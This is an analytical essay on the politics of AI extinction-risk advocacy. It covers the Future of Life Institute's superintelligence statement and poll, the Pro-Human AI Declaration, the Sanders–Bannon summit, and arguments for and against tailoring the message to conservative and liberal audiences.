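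Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported that Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* drew more than 29,000 signatures in its first days, and the count later reached 71,390. Because people chose whether to sign, the count doesn't measure how either party's voters feel. The institute's poll is more useful, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result. He said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% would include people with no opinion. In the poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe.

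*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March, with 33 principles. The coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration includes "faith communities" and family bonds as well as shared prosperity and a rule against monopolies, so conservatives and liberals can each find their own language in it. Neither the preamble nor the principles mention human extinction, which the October statement had named as a possible outcome. The closest they come is a principle that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future".

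In September 2026 the same institute had Sanders and Bannon speak one after the other in Washington. Bannon said that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Both attacked the technology billionaires, but *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that they disagreed sharply about China. The remedies advocates propose differ as much within the right as between right and left.

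| Speaker | Pace of development | China |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | Safety without slowing down | Stay ahead in both capability and safety |
| Miller | Stop all work on superintelligence | Persuade China to stop as well |
| Bannon | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and vet models before release | Cut China off from American chips and technology |
| Sanders | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems | Negotiate a treaty |

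Miller and Sanders want nearly the same policy, though they share almost no vocabulary. Miller and AE Studio both appealed to conservatives, but one asked them to speed up AI development and the other asked them to stop it.

### The case for tailoring

The argument for addressing each side differently has four premises:

1. People judge a warning partly by the values they already hold.
2. Few people who warn about AI are conservative, so their usual arguments leave out much of what conservatives care about.
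3. When only one side takes up a danger, the other comes to see it as that side's cause.
4. Lasting laws and treaties need support from both sides.

Tailored wording has mostly made little difference in experiments, and most conservatives, like most liberals, put care for others first. There are few conservatives in the field, but that doesn't show that the usual warning about existential risk fails with them.

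The third premise has better support, because Republicans became more sceptical about climate change after Democratic politicians championed it. That finding concerns who spoke, so it supports recruiting conservative speakers more than rewriting speeches. One reader of AE Studio's essay expected Democrats to adopt AI safety and suggested making extinction risk a conservative issue first. In another discussion, someone objected that this would polarise the issue just as badly. The fourth premise is hard to dispute for treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

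### Objections to tailoring, and the replies

**Each audience also hears what advocates tell the other.** Sanders's warnings reach conservatives, and Chastain's *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation* (2026) treated one as a pretext for rules that could strengthen the monopolies Sanders opposes. On the far left, World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and union leaders of legitimising "the fascist right" by sharing a platform with Bannon. Both articles are strongly partisan, and neither shows how ordinary voters reacted.

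The usual reply is that speakers should tell one side only what they would repeat in front of the other. Someone could tell the roofer that AI companies are endangering the country and tell the nurse that they are gambling with workers' lives, because both statements can be true. It would be deceitful to tell the roofer that no new rules are needed and the nurse that strict rules are. AE Studio and Miller both published their pitches on LessWrong, where few readers are conservative, so neither was hiding anything. But a liberal who read Miller's comparison between AI systems and immigrants might still be offended and want nothing more to do with the cause.

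**Populist language may create a new division.** A commenter on a rationalist forum argued that attacks on "elites" would appeal to conservatives but make liberals wary. Another asked whether Sanders's speeches had that effect, a good reply because he and Bannon both denounce "oligarchs". *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* adds that the populist movement is growing anyway, and that a broad coalition requires some ideological discomfort.

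Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement could damage the experts' credibility and could drop existential risk as it takes on everyone's concerns. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will ignore groups that stay out of politics. Leicht's fear has some support, since the Pro-Human declaration leaves out extinction and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. But the declaration kept the ban on superintelligence, which may matter more than the reasons people give for supporting it.

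Calling developers traitors may also encourage violence. Transformer reports that in April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk. One attack can't show what effect harsh language has, and the article suggests that political organising gives angry people a safer outlet. Speakers can still call for a ban without calling anyone a traitor or an apostate.

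**Arguing from values one does not hold is insincere.** A reader asked Miller whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and suggested that pretending to would be manipulative. He answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he did not object to modest genetic selection. He opposed contempt for religion and the wish to replace humanity. His position is coherent, but people who heard him condemn "apostates to our faith" probably thought he was a believer.

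AE Studio advised against "feigning allegiance" and recommended finding more genuine conservatives to make the case. An advocate who doesn't share the audience's beliefs can also say so. An atheist could tell a church group, "I don't share your faith, but if you believe that God made human beings for a purpose, you have a reason to object when a company tries to replace them." Listeners can then judge the argument without being misled about the speaker.
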